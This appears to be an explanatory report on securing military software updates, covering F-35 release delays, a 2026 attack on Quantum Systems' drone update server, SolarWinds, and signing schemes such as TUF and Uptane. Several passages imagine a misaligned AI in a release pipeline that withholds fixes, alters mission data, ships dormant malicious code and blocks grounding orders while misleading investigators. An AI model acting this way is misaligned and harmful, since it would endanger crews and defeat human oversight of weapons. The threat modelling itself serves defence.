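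Unlike the other buyers, Israel negotiated the right to install its own software, operate outside ALIS and ODIN, and carry out heavy maintenance at home. It also has its own test aircraft. A failure or a hostile order in the central logistics network would therefore do less harm to Israel's jets than to Belgium's. But Israel still needs parts from abroad, and the Spectrum Warfare Wing lists it among the countries that pay for mission data work in the United States.

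### Forty-five months and one night

Armed forces have good reason to want faster updates, because an enemy can change a radar or a jamming method within weeks, and a weapon that cannot adapt becomes easier to defeat. Sherbinin and Gray argue that the side that improves its software faster will gain more with every round of fighting. They point to Tesla, which fixed millions of cars by sending them new software when another carmaker would have had to recall them.

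Fast updates also help defenders close security holes. Kevin Coggins of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a single patch for an older weapon might take five years, partly because the weapon may have to go back to a depot. Until then, an intruder who knows about the flaw can use it.

The F-35 has moved in the other direction. DOT&E compares the last three releases for the older jets:

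| Release | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | Planned release | Actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Still waiting in September 2025 |

By September 2025, more than 45 months had passed since the first test flight of 30R08. Sherbinin and Gray report nightly drone software updates in Ukraine, though they don't say how many of them fail. A team updating every night would have issued about 1,370 releases in those 45 months.

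Some of the difference is justified, because a bad update to a fighter can kill its pilot, while losing a small drone costs little. In the 2025 fiscal year, the F-35's testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. Under a nightly update schedule, soldiers rather than testers would have discovered such faults, perhaps on every drone at once.

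Sabotage can still go unnoticed when testing is slow. The F-35's test team completed only three of nine planned cyber tests in that fiscal year, mostly because it had lost staff. DOT&E had already warned that more frequent releases were straining the cyber testers, and that some capabilities would reach the field without full security testing. If the programme does speed up, it will need more cyber testers.

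### Withholding software and pushing it

The kill-switch debate is mostly about the power to withhold software from the jets, which is usually easier to obtain than the power to push harmful software to them. The Aviationist lists four things that an outsider would probably need in order to change the F-35's software: the signing and encryption keys, the build systems, the testing systems and the distribution channels. Suppose an intruder has an independent 10 per cent chance of capturing each. The chance of capturing all four is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, while the chance of capturing at least one, which may be enough to hold up a release, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

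These numbers flatter the defence against an insider. A harmful change that a developer adds before signing only has to survive testing.

A misaligned AI would need only fairly modest access to withhold software. If it sorted defect reports, scheduled tests or allocated spare parts, it could delay releases and keep jets on the ground without sending anything to an aircraft. The delays might look ordinary, since 30R08 was already two and a half years late without sabotage. Washington has reasons not to cut off a customer, because doing so would breach contracts and frighten other customers, but an AI might not care about either. Withholding software works slowly, though, and gives the AI no weapons. It would matter mainly if the AI, or someone it was helping, could take advantage of a weaker air force months later.

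An AI that could push software to the F-35 would have more control over the jets, and mission data may be an easier target than the flight software. According to a December 2024 report on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *mission data files* page, Colonel Larry Fenner, commander of the Spectrum Warfare Wing, was looking for tools to automate key parts of the wing's work. An AI doing that work would have legitimate access to files that shape what pilots see as a threat. It could alter the files to mislead pilots or send them along a dangerous route, and one set of bad files might affect several countries.

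Even then, it would not command the aircraft. A pilot who sees something strange can question it, call another jet, turn back or decline to fire. An uncrewed aircraft that received its software through the same channels would have nobody on board to do any of this.

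## The 2026 attack on Quantum Systems' update server

Quantum Systems, a company near Munich, builds a small reconnaissance drone called the Vector. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, calls it the Falke and flies it from the ground with a program named QBase. In late October 2026 the company discovered that intruders had broken into its network and put a malicious file on the server from which customers download QBase updates. The Bundeswehr stopped flying the company's drones until around mid-November.

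Quantum Systems could afford decent security. It announced that it had raised €340 million in 2025, which it called the largest private raise in Europe's "dual-use" sector, meaning firms that sell to both armies and civilians (Quantum Systems, 2025).

### From late October to 13 November

The *Financial Times* and *Der Spiegel* broke the story on 12 November. Federalna's *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (2026), which summarises the *Spiegel* report, reports that the Bundeswehr decided in October to ground the whole fleet. The most detailed account is Antipov's *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (2026), which draws on both publications. The false update travelled from the company's server to servers at the Bundeswehr and other customers. An irregularity in its delivery aroused suspicion, and the military stopped flying the drones until it understood what had happened.

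Коммерсантъ's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026) gives another version of the discovery, in which a check on the customers' servers turned up the fake. The company credited its own staff. Its statement of 12 November, headed "Cyberattack defeated", described an active attack by "hostile actors" and said that its IT and security teams had contained the threat with the authorities' help. InternetUA's *Виробник дронів для України Quantum Systems зазнав кібератаки* (2026) quotes the statement and adds that the German defence ministry declined to comment. All three versions could be true if an odd delivery led someone to check the file and the company then investigated, but it is unclear who noticed first.

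The next day a company spokesperson told Reuters that all its drones worldwide, including the Bundeswehr's, were operating normally again, and that only the Bundeswehr had suspended flights. The Burmese broadcaster DVB (2026) carried the Reuters story. If flights stopped in the last days of October, the grounding lasted about two weeks.

### What nobody has established

The grounding is the best-supported part of the story, because the company confirmed it and had no reason to invent it. The evidence for the update server's role comes from press reports. Anadolu notes that *Der Spiegel* relied on unnamed security sources, and the *Financial Times* may have spoken to the same people.

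Nobody has confirmed that the malicious file altered the software on any aircraft. Antipov says it is also unknown how many customers installed the file and whether the intruders gained lasting access to any customer's network. The company has not disclosed how the intruders got in or what the file did. It has published no technical traces that other QBase users could search for on their computers, though it may have sent some to customers privately.

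The accounts differ on what kind of file it was. Anadolu describes malicious code inside an update for QBase, while Коммерсантъ describes a malicious program disguised as an official update. If the code was inside a genuine release, the intruders may have reached the company's build system, where they could have tampered with other products too. They would have needed only control of the update server to distribute a disguised program. None of the accounts mentions whether the file carried a valid signature, a safeguard that intruders got around in the 2020 SolarWinds attack.

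The company also said that operating its drones posed no risk to users. This assurance covers the period after it had contained the attack, and DVB's version says there is "no longer" a danger. It is weak evidence that users were safe in the days before, when the file was already on customers' servers.

The attackers are still unknown, and the public prosecutor general in Bamberg is investigating, according to the dpa-AFX report *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026). Federalna reports that Germany's military counter-intelligence service, domestic intelligence agency and information security office are taking part in the inquiry. The company said that firms become targets because they support Ukraine, which points towards Russia without naming it. Russia has an obvious motive, but that is not evidence that it carried out the attack.

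### What control of a ground station allows

QBase lets operators plan missions, control flights and process the information the drones collect. Whoever controls it therefore has considerable power, even without changing any software on the aircraft.

Malicious code in QBase could in principle give a drone orders, for example by changing its planned route. The drone would accept the change because it came from a genuine ground station, but the crew might notice the aircraft turning the wrong way and could then land it or stop using the program.

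The crew would have more trouble noticing altered information. The Vector carries cameras and no weapons, but artillery may fire at what it finds. If a compromised QBase shifted the reported position of a tank column by 500 metres, shells would land in the wrong place even though the drone had flown perfectly. For a reconnaissance fleet, the power to alter what commanders see may be the most dangerous of the four, since it can redirect weapons that don't run the compromised program.

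It is not publicly known whether the intruders could have gone on to change the software on the aircraft. Some drone makers, including Auterion, deliver aircraft updates through their ground-control program. If an attacker takes over the ground station in such a system, the drone's own signature check may be the last barrier protecting the flight software.

The fourth power, cutting off service, is the only one that visibly took effect, and the Bundeswehr used it on its own fleet. The Bundeswehr stopped using drones already in service because it no longer trusted them, whereas the 2025 attack on Russia's "1001" servers mainly delayed drones that were still waiting for conversion.

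A compromised ground station could also leak its operators' locations and planned flights. Spying isn't among the four powers because it doesn't move any weapons, but it is a plausible aim for an attack on a company whose drones fly in Ukraine.

The case also shows that the count of approvals for the hypothetical fleet of 5,000 drones left out ground software. In that example, someone who controlled only the update server could do no more than withhold updates, because the drones rejected unsigned code. But QBase runs on computers on the ground, so the drones' signature check doesn't cover it. Unless those computers check updates themselves, anyone who controls the update server can change the program that sends the orders. An intruder would then need only one administrator account to compromise every ground station that installs the update.

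### What stopped the attack

According to Antipov, the attack was caught largely because someone noticed that an update had arrived in an unusual way and was suspicious enough to act. This is hard to do consistently, since most odd updates are presumably harmless and investigating every one takes a lot of time.

The update's route may also have helped, because it went to servers that the customers ran themselves, where their staff could examine it and keep it from spreading further. A drone that fetched its software directly from the maker would have given the Bundeswehr no such place to examine it. The way the update was delivered also gave staff a clue they could notice without understanding the code.

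The Bundeswehr then stopped using all of the company's drones, as Euronews' *Bundeswehr besorgt nach Cyberangriff auf deutsche Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026) reports. The response was blunt but sensible while nobody knew which ground stations were affected. Grounding works even if the defenders don't understand the malicious code, because a drone that stays in its case cannot carry out a bad order. In terms of the four conditions for a seizure, grounding removes the attacker's reach and gives the defenders time. It is also easy to reverse.

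It would have done less for drones already in the air. A crew can recall a drone only if the ground station still relays the crew's orders, and the ground station was the part under suspicion.

### The cost of grounding

The suspension kept the company out of recent military exercises, Antipov reports, citing the *Financial Times*. This is a small loss for an army at peace. The order also covered only Quantum Systems' aircraft. Federalna calls the company one of the Bundeswehr's key drone suppliers, so the army presumably had other drones it could use, though these may not have been good substitutes for the Vector.

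An army at war would lose far more by grounding its fleet. Suppose one more day of flying carries a probability *p* of a harmful takeover, the takeover would cause a loss *L*, and a day of flying is worth *C*. Grounding makes sense when *pL* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. To use invented figures, if a day's reconnaissance is worth 1 unit in peacetime and a takeover would cause a loss of 200, the army should stop flying once the daily risk passes 0.5 per cent. In a war, the day might be worth 20 units and the loss might be 1,000, which would raise the threshold to 2 per cent, four times the peacetime level.

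The customers' behaviour fits this only partly. Ukrainian forces use the company's drones in combat and did not suspend them, if the spokesperson was right that only the Bundeswehr had. *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026) lists Ukraine among the users of QBase updates, but it isn't clear whether any Ukrainian unit received the malicious update. Spain and the Netherlands also buy from the company, and their forces kept flying in peacetime. They may not have received the file, or may have judged the danger differently.

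The stakes of such an attack are likely to rise. 24 Канал's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026) reports that Quantum Systems plans to supply Ukraine with tens of thousands of SPYS interceptors, drones meant to stop Russia's jet-powered attack drones. The company also sells Mosaic, a software platform for managing drones. If the interceptors all depended on the same software and Ukraine had to ground them, Russian drones would get through while engineers looked for the fault, so Ukraine might reasonably decide to keep flying suspect interceptors.

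An attacker can exploit this dilemma without controlling a drone. If one suspicious file grounds a fleet for two weeks, four such files a year would ground it for 56 days, or about 15 per cent of the year. Commanders might also tire of the alarms and start to ignore them, which could let a later attack succeed. If the attacker only wanted to ground the German drones, the company's headline "Cyberattack defeated" would be hard to accept.

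Having several makers helps only if their aircraft don't share the compromised part. In July 2026, infrastructure was reportedly compromised at CubePilot, which makes flight controllers (autopilots) that other manufacturers build into their own aircraft. This doesn't mean that CubePilot's firmware is unsafe. But a bad release would affect the aircraft themselves, which the German file is not known to have reached, and grounding one brand would not contain it. An army would first have to find out which of its drones contained the part, and some owners may not have a list.

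### An update that arrives on time

The false QBase update was apparently noticed because it arrived outside the release schedule. An intruder could have avoided this by waiting for the next scheduled release. More customers would probably have installed the file then, because people tend to accept an update they are expecting.

If Kommersant is right that a check of the servers exposed the file, customers might have caught it with the same check even if it had arrived on time. How likely this is depends on how well the intruders had hidden their code, and that is not public.

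An AI system that prepared releases for a drone maker would not need to break in or guess the schedule. It might write the change, build the release, draft the release notes, and publish everything on the expected day from its own account. If such an AI were misaligned, the delivery would still look normal because it would be genuine. The Bundeswehr's suspicion would probably not have been enough to stop it.

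An insider AI would also have disadvantages. The company's records would show which account made the change, and a human reviewer might reject it. Customers could check whether a newly updated ground station contacted unfamiliar computers. These defences work less well against a change that does nothing until a certain date or event, and a staged rollout would also show no harm before then. An independent build would not help if the harmful change was already in the source code, because both builds would include it. Someone would have to find it by reading the code or by testing the software under the conditions that trigger it.

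Recovery would also be harder. Quantum Systems could treat its attackers as outsiders, lock them out and then announce that the fleet was safe. If the attacker were an AI that the company relied on for its software, its engineers might not suspect it, and might ask it to help investigate and write the repaired release. The Bundeswehr would then be relying on the AI that had caused the grounding when deciding to lift it. A customer could reduce this danger by having people outside the company examine the repair with tools that the company's AI had not supplied.

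The German grounding was easier than grounding later fleets may be, because soldiers set up and launch the Vector. The order to stop only had to reach those soldiers, who could comply by not launching it. In a fleet that launches itself from unattended containers, the order would have to pass through software. If that software took its updates from the same server, a misaligned AI might be able to block the grounding as well, and someone would have to go to each container and switch it off by hand.

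## SolarWinds and the rules for signing software releases

In spring 2020, up to 18,000 customers of SolarWinds, a Texas software company, downloaded updates that Russian intelligence had altered. The updates had a valid company signature, which the false QBase file may have lacked, so any computer that checked the signature would have accepted them.

### What a signature proves

Code signing starts with a hash, a number that a program calculates from the contents of a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number for a file of any size. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A drone that has the right hash can therefore check whether a file is intact.

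The drone still has to get the right hash from someone it can trust, so the maker creates two linked keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and uses it to turn a hash into a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. If a release has the hash 4, the maker calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The drone calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use numbers with 600 digits or more.

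The public key needs protection too, because an intruder who replaces it with their own can sign software that the drone will accept. Makers can burn the key into the processor at the factory so that later software cannot change it. This gives the drone a hardware root of trust. Each time the drone starts, a small permanent program in the chip checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, until the flight software is running. Engineers call this secure boot. Without it, a drone may check an update properly before installing it and still run software that someone altered afterward.

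A key burned into a chip is hard to replace if a thief gets the matching private key. Careful makers therefore keep that private key offline and use it only to approve other keys, which they use for daily signing and can change more easily.

None of these checks covers what happened to the software before the maker signed it.

### The attack on SolarWinds

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* dates the first intrusion to January 2019 and attributes the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The intruders put test code into Orion that autumn, and in February 2020 they began adding a back door. Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June.

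SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the intruders altered the software while the automated build system was turning source code into a finished program, and left the stored source code unchanged. A developer who reread the source would therefore have found nothing wrong. Krebs on Security (2020) cites the security firm FireEye's finding that the updates carried a SolarWinds digital certificate. The intruders did not need to steal the signing key because SolarWinds signed the altered software itself.

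Something similar had happened in 2008 to Red Hat, which makes a version of the Linux operating system. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, describe how an intruder got Red Hat's system to sign several malicious versions of a security program. The key was stored in special hardware and, as far as Red Hat could tell, never left it. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key. A drone maker gains little by keeping its key in such hardware if the hardware signs whatever the build system sends it.

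About 33,000 customers used Orion, and SolarWinds told regulators that fewer than 18,000 of them may have installed an affected version, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. The company later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of those 18,000, or about 0.6 per cent. SolarWinds benefits from a low number, but it says that US government estimates agree. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

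The number was small mainly because the intruders were spies, who chose only a few valuable targets. An attacker who wanted to disable a drone fleet would use every copy. SolarWinds also points out that the back door was useless on servers without internet access, because it could not contact its controllers. Keeping servers offline therefore protects against spying and against retasking weapons one order at a time, but it would not stop code that, like Stuxnet, already contained its instructions.

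It took about eight months to discover the attack. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later warned SolarWinds. The spies' activity after the update therefore seems to have exposed them, and code that did nothing until the day of an attack would have left less to find.

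The intruders had been inside SolarWinds for at least nine months before their test run, but a misaligned AI that ran a build system would have the access it needed from the start.

SolarWinds replaced its signing certificate, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. A new certificate alone would not have prevented a repeat, because the old one had worked as designed. More usefully, SolarWinds began building each release in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results.

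Such comparisons work best with reproducible builds. Two ordinary builds of the same source often differ slightly, for example because each contains the time it ran. Engineers can remove these differences so that every uncompromised build produces the same program, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. If an intruder has an independent 5 per cent chance of controlling each build system, the chance of controlling two is 0.25 per cent, and the chance of controlling three is about 0.01 per cent. Under a U.S. Army (2024) policy, builds "should be reproducible to enable the detection of compromised build platforms". This is a recommendation, whereas the policy requires builds of production software to run on certified platforms.

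### The Update Framework, role by role

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to survive the theft of signing keys. In most of the update systems they examined, one stolen key was enough to install malicious software on every user's computer. TUF grew out of an updater for the anonymity software Tor. It assumes that the developers' internal processes are secure, so it would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack.

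TUF divides the authority over updates among four roles, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes. Each role has its own keys and signs its own file, which expires on a set date:

- **Root** lists the keys that belong to each role and how many of them must sign.
- **Targets** lists the approved updates, with the hash and size of each.
- **Snapshot** records which versions of the targets lists belong together. The 2010 paper calls this role "release".
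- **Timestamp** identifies the newest snapshot. Its file may expire after only a day or two, so a server signs a new one often.

A drone or ground station checking for an update first fetches the timestamp file. If there is a new snapshot, the device fetches that, then the new targets list, and finally the update, whose hash must match the one in the list. The table shows what a thief could do with each role's keys, assuming the thief can also intercept and answer the device's requests.

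| Stolen keys | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates until one of the other files expires |
| Snapshot | Nothing without other keys |
| Targets | Nothing without other keys |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide updates for longer, and combine files from different releases |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install malicious software |
| Root | Install malicious software, after naming new keys for every role |

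The protection is weaker than the table suggests. The timestamp key normally sits on a networked server that signs automatically, and some organisations do the same with the snapshot key. An intruder who takes over that server needs only the targets keys to install anything. Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend requiring multiple signatures for targets and root, even if only two out of two, and accept a single key for the other roles. They add that keys stored in the same place offer no more security than one key.

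Splitting the roles also makes recovery easier. After an intrusion in 2008, the Linux distribution Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had. Under TUF, the holders of the root keys would sign a new list of keys that left out the stolen ones. If the thief also had the root keys, the maker would need another trusted channel, which for a drone fleet probably means having technicians connect to each drone by cable.

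The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. A camera supplier could be allowed to sign only the camera's software, so someone who stole its key could not sign software for the flight controller. In a trial with Python's public library collection, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role.

An expired timestamp file should stop a drone from installing software but not from taking off. A drone that has spent six months in a crate will contain an expired file, and if it could not fly without a new one, an enemy could ground it by blocking its connection to the server. Checking expiry also requires a correct clock. Sharifi and colleagues note that civilian satellite navigation signals are unencrypted and open to manipulation. A drone that sets its clock by them could therefore accept an old file as current.

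### Uptane's two repositories and public release logs

TUF gives every user the same list of updates, but vehicles in a fleet may carry different computers and need different software. Uptane adapts TUF for such vehicles. An earlier version of the Uptane standard describes two repositories, called Image and Director. The Image repository holds all approved software, whose makers can keep the important signing keys offline. The Director selects the software for each vehicle, so its keys have to be online. The vehicle's main computer installs a program only if both repositories have approved it.

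An intruder who takes over the Director can withhold updates or send a vehicle genuine software that doesn't suit it, but cannot make it accept code that wasn't signed with the Image keys. An intruder with only the Image keys can approve a malicious program, but the Director will not instruct any vehicle to install it, so controlling the fleet requires both. This protection is weaker for a vehicle's smallest computers, which may check only the Director's signature and rely on the main computer for the other checks.

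An attacker who has both sets of keys can also use the Director to stay hidden. The attacker could send the malicious release to 50 drones in one brigade and the normal one to everyone else, so the maker's engineers might never see the malicious release.

A public release log makes this harder. The maker enters the hash of every signed release in a record that anyone can copy and nobody can alter undetected. Vehicles reject any release missing from the log. An attacker can still add an entry, but the maker's staff may spot a release they did not make. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites. Foreign buyers of the F-35 could use one to check that they had all received the same flight software for their type of jet, but not to check that the software was safe.

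Armed forces may want to hide the timing of weapon updates from enemies, so they might share the log only with the maker and trusted allies. The log alone would have done little against the SolarWinds attack, because each altered update matched a release that the company intended to make. It would have helped if customers' engineers could also have rebuilt Orion from its source code and compared the hashes.

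### Key holders and shared causes

Threshold approval, which requires signatures from at least *k* of *n* key holders, makes stolen keys less useful. If each holder is independently compromised with probability *p*, the chance that an attacker controls at least *k* of them is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* holders. With *p* at 5 per cent and two of three holders required to sign, that chance is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single signer.

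The holders are rarely independent, though. They may use the same kind of laptop, depend on one administrator, or all sign a hash from the same compromised build system. Suppose a shared cause has a 1 per cent chance of compromising everyone. If *P* is the chance from the previous paragraph, the total becomes 0.01 + 0.99*P*. The last column of the table assumes that each holder has an 80 per cent chance of being available on a given day.

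| Signatures needed | Compromised, independent causes only | Compromised, with a 1% shared cause | Holders who can block a release | Chance that enough are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 1 | 80% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 1 | 64% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 1.72% | 2 | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% | 3 | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% | 1 | 33% |

With three of five signatures required, the shared cause accounts for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk. Requiring all five removes almost all the rest, but lowers the total only from 1.11 to 1.00 per cent. An army would gain more from giving its key holders different equipment and letting them check separate builds. Samuel and colleagues similarly advise using different types of keys and different software to generate them. They also warn that nobody can clearly quantify the risk to a key, so the pattern in the table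 is more reliable than the numbers.

Any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block a release. Under a five-of-five rule, one stubborn, absent or compromised holder is enough, so an attacker who only wants to withhold a security fix needs to compromise just one. The chance that at least one of the five is compromised is 23 per cent, even if holders are compromised independently.

Checking also takes time. If each holder spends four hours examining a release, three signatures take 12 hours in sequence. Holders could work in parallel, but a fleet with nightly updates would still need 1,095 signatures a year under a three-of-five rule, an average of 219 from each holder. After the first hundred uneventful releases, some holders would probably stop looking closely. If the AI that wrote the code also checked it, a single fault in that AI could again affect both the code and the check.

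### Updating a few drones first

A staged rollout is meant to catch harm that the signers missed. The hypothetical army with 5,000 drones might update 50 of them (1 per cent), wait three days, extend the update to 500 (10 per cent), wait another three days, and then update the rest.

If a bad release causes a visible fault in 2 per cent of updated drones each day, the chance of seeing at least one fault in the first stage is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. If one appears there, the army would have 50 suspect drones instead of 5,000. A fault that affects only one drone in 10,000 each day has just a 15 per cent chance of appearing in either of the first two stages.

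Dormant code causes no faults during the rollout, so testing 500 drones reveals no more than testing five. GAO reports that the SolarWinds code stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation to avoid detection. A drone release with the same delay would reach the whole fleet after six days, eight days before the first 50 drones showed a fault. A first stage of three weeks would reveal the problem before the release went further. But if the code is set to activate on a fixed date, an attacker can choose one long after the rollout ends, and it will activate on all 5,000 drones that day.

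Testers can move a drone's clock forward in the laboratory, which exposes simple date triggers but may miss code that waits for a particular place or radio signal. The army could also keep 500 drones on an older release at all times. This would limit the damage to the other 4,500 drones, though the 500 would lack recent security fixes.

Releasing updates in stages delays urgent fixes in wartime. If an enemy introduces a new jamming method and engineers write a fix that night, 99 per cent of the fleet will go without it for the first three days and 90 per cent for the next three. Commanders will be tempted to skip the stages for urgent updates, so an attacker has good reason to make a malicious update look urgent.

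### Release approval in the US military

Before software can run on a US military network, it needs an "authority to operate", a formal approval traditionally based on a one-time assessment. The office of the Pentagon's chief information officer promotes continuous authorisation instead. Under this approach, officials approve a software factory (the people, tools and automated processes that produce the software) and then monitor it as it releases new versions.

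The Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* announced a related programme in April 2025. Carpenter's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) describes an outside organisation assessing the supplier's software before the department approves it and monitors it continuously. More than 400 industry responses informed the plan, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*. Companies warned that older systems, some with code from the 1990s, would struggle to meet the standards. Assessors with the technical skill and clearance to examine classified software are also scarce. If a handful of them end up checking most suppliers, they will themselves become a shared cause of failure across those suppliers.

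The Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense) issued *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a department-wide instruction that took effect on 8 September. Vance (2026) reports in *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* that it requires military organisations to treat their automated build and release systems as critical infrastructure. They must also assess the risks of outside components and keep a software bill of materials, a list of everything a program contains. Harper (2026) adds in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a human must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security.

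The rules on outside components address a real weakness. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) cites a catalogue of 107 ways to attack software while people are writing, building or distributing it. The catalogue links these attacks to 94 real incidents. But a bill of materials would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds back door, because the intruders had hidden it inside one of Orion's own files.

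The Army went further in October with Project Gatekeeper. Companies submit code to an isolated environment, where AI scans it, and officials want approval to take minutes instead of months (Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*). Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to "get the green check mark from our pipeline". He argues that without such a system he cannot be sure how their code reaches the Army. That is a good reason to send all code through one system. Immediate feedback will help companies fix mistakes, but a dishonest company could also use it to learn what the scanner misses.

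Continuous authorisation is a reasonable answer to slow paperwork, which did not keep the altered Orion updates out of federal agencies. However, much of the decision then depends on the system that checks releases rather than on a separate review of each one. An intruder who controlled that system might get a bad release approved for every programme that used it. The department's chief software officer, Rob Vietmeyer, wants officials to decide on updates using live risk dashboards. If the intruder could alter the dashboard too, the release would look safe to those officials and they would approve it.

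### Drones without secure boot

All these precautions depend on the drone rejecting software without the right signatures, and many cheap drones may not. Sharifi and colleagues find that limits on size, weight and power keep conventional security measures off small aircraft. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, report that off-the-shelf drones lack the hardware and software support to enforce even temporary no-fly zones.

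Weight justifies leaving out some defences more than others. A system that looks for intruders uses power throughout a flight, whereas a signature check at startup takes a fraction of a second on many modern processors. The bigger obstacles to secure boot are probably the work of managing keys for thousands of aircraft and users' wish to change the software themselves. The Russian volunteers behind the "1001" firmware could convert DJI drones into weapons only because they found a way to replace the manufacturer's software. Ukrainian engineers who update equipment every night would not want a drone that accepted code only from its manufacturer.

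An army could give a unit's engineers a key to sign software fixes they make near the front. The unit's drones would then accept those fixes and still reject software from outsiders. But a key kept in a field workshop is easier to steal than one in a vault, so it should work only on that unit's drones and expire within days.

Some attack drones fly only once and may never receive an update, so their most important release is the one the factory installs. If the factory loads the same altered program onto 6,700 drones that have no update channel, technicians would have to open the crates and reload each drone by hand.

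## Collaborative Combat Aircraft and shared autonomy software

Besides signing updates and rolling them out in stages, an air force can use software from several companies, so that one bad release reaches only part of its fleet. The US Air Force could do this with its new drone wingmen, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), but it plans to choose one main supplier for the software that flies their missions.

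### Two builders and six software companies

A CCA is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. A human pilot in the formation gives it a mission, and its software works out how to fly the mission. *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) puts the price at under $30 million per aircraft, about a third that of an F-35.

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force chose General Atomics to build the FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril to build the FQ-44A Fury, the first CCAs. The service wanted more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and in September its secretary, Troy Meink, said it intended to have at least 500 in service by 2032 (DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026)). Prototypes of both have fired missiles at digital targets over the Mojave Desert, the Fury in July and the Vengeance in November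 (DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026)).

The Air Force is buying the software separately. Its announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, names six companies that may compete to supply it over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money for the first of two six-month contests. The Air Force plans to choose a "primary mission autonomy provider" by summer 2027, though it can still buy licences from any of the six.

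Anduril had apparently lost an earlier round. In September 2025 a source told Breaking Defense that Anduril's software had been eliminated, leaving Collins to supply software for the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI to supply it for Anduril's. Anduril seems to have kept developing its software with its own money, and nine months later it was competing again.

### Flight software and the AI pilot

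It could return because the Air Force owns the design that connects the software to the aircraft, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The design divides the autonomy software into two parts. The aircraft's maker writes the flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft stable and safe. Mission autonomy, which airmen call the AI pilot, makes the tactical decisions and can come from another company. For example, if the AI pilot decides to turn towards an enemy aircraft, it sends the command through a standard interface, and the flight autonomy moves the control surfaces.

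Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* describes a February 2026 test in which Shield AI's Hivemind flew the Fury and then handed control to Anduril's Lattice in flight. Shield AI says fitting Hivemind to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. After that, changing the software takes hours, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official page for the architecture.

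The division also allows faster updates, because a vendor can change the AI pilot without engineers having to prove again that the aircraft is safe to fly. This should spare the CCAs some of the F-35's delays. It also gives limited protection against faults, since the flight autonomy should keep the aircraft in the air if the AI pilot software crashes.

That protection doesn't extend to a harmful mission. The flight autonomy is designed to fly the aircraft safely, so it would presumably carry out a malicious turn towards a friendly base like any other turn. The separation also removes a reason for slow testing, so a malicious change to the AI pilot may face fewer checks than one to the flight software.

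### The layers that different weapons share

Hivemind has flown the Fury, General Atomics' older MQ-20 Avenger, several Kratos drones and a variant of the UH-72 Lakota helicopter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It has since flown Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ, and Shield AI is building its own jet around the software. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind flew CCAs in formation in November 2026 and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

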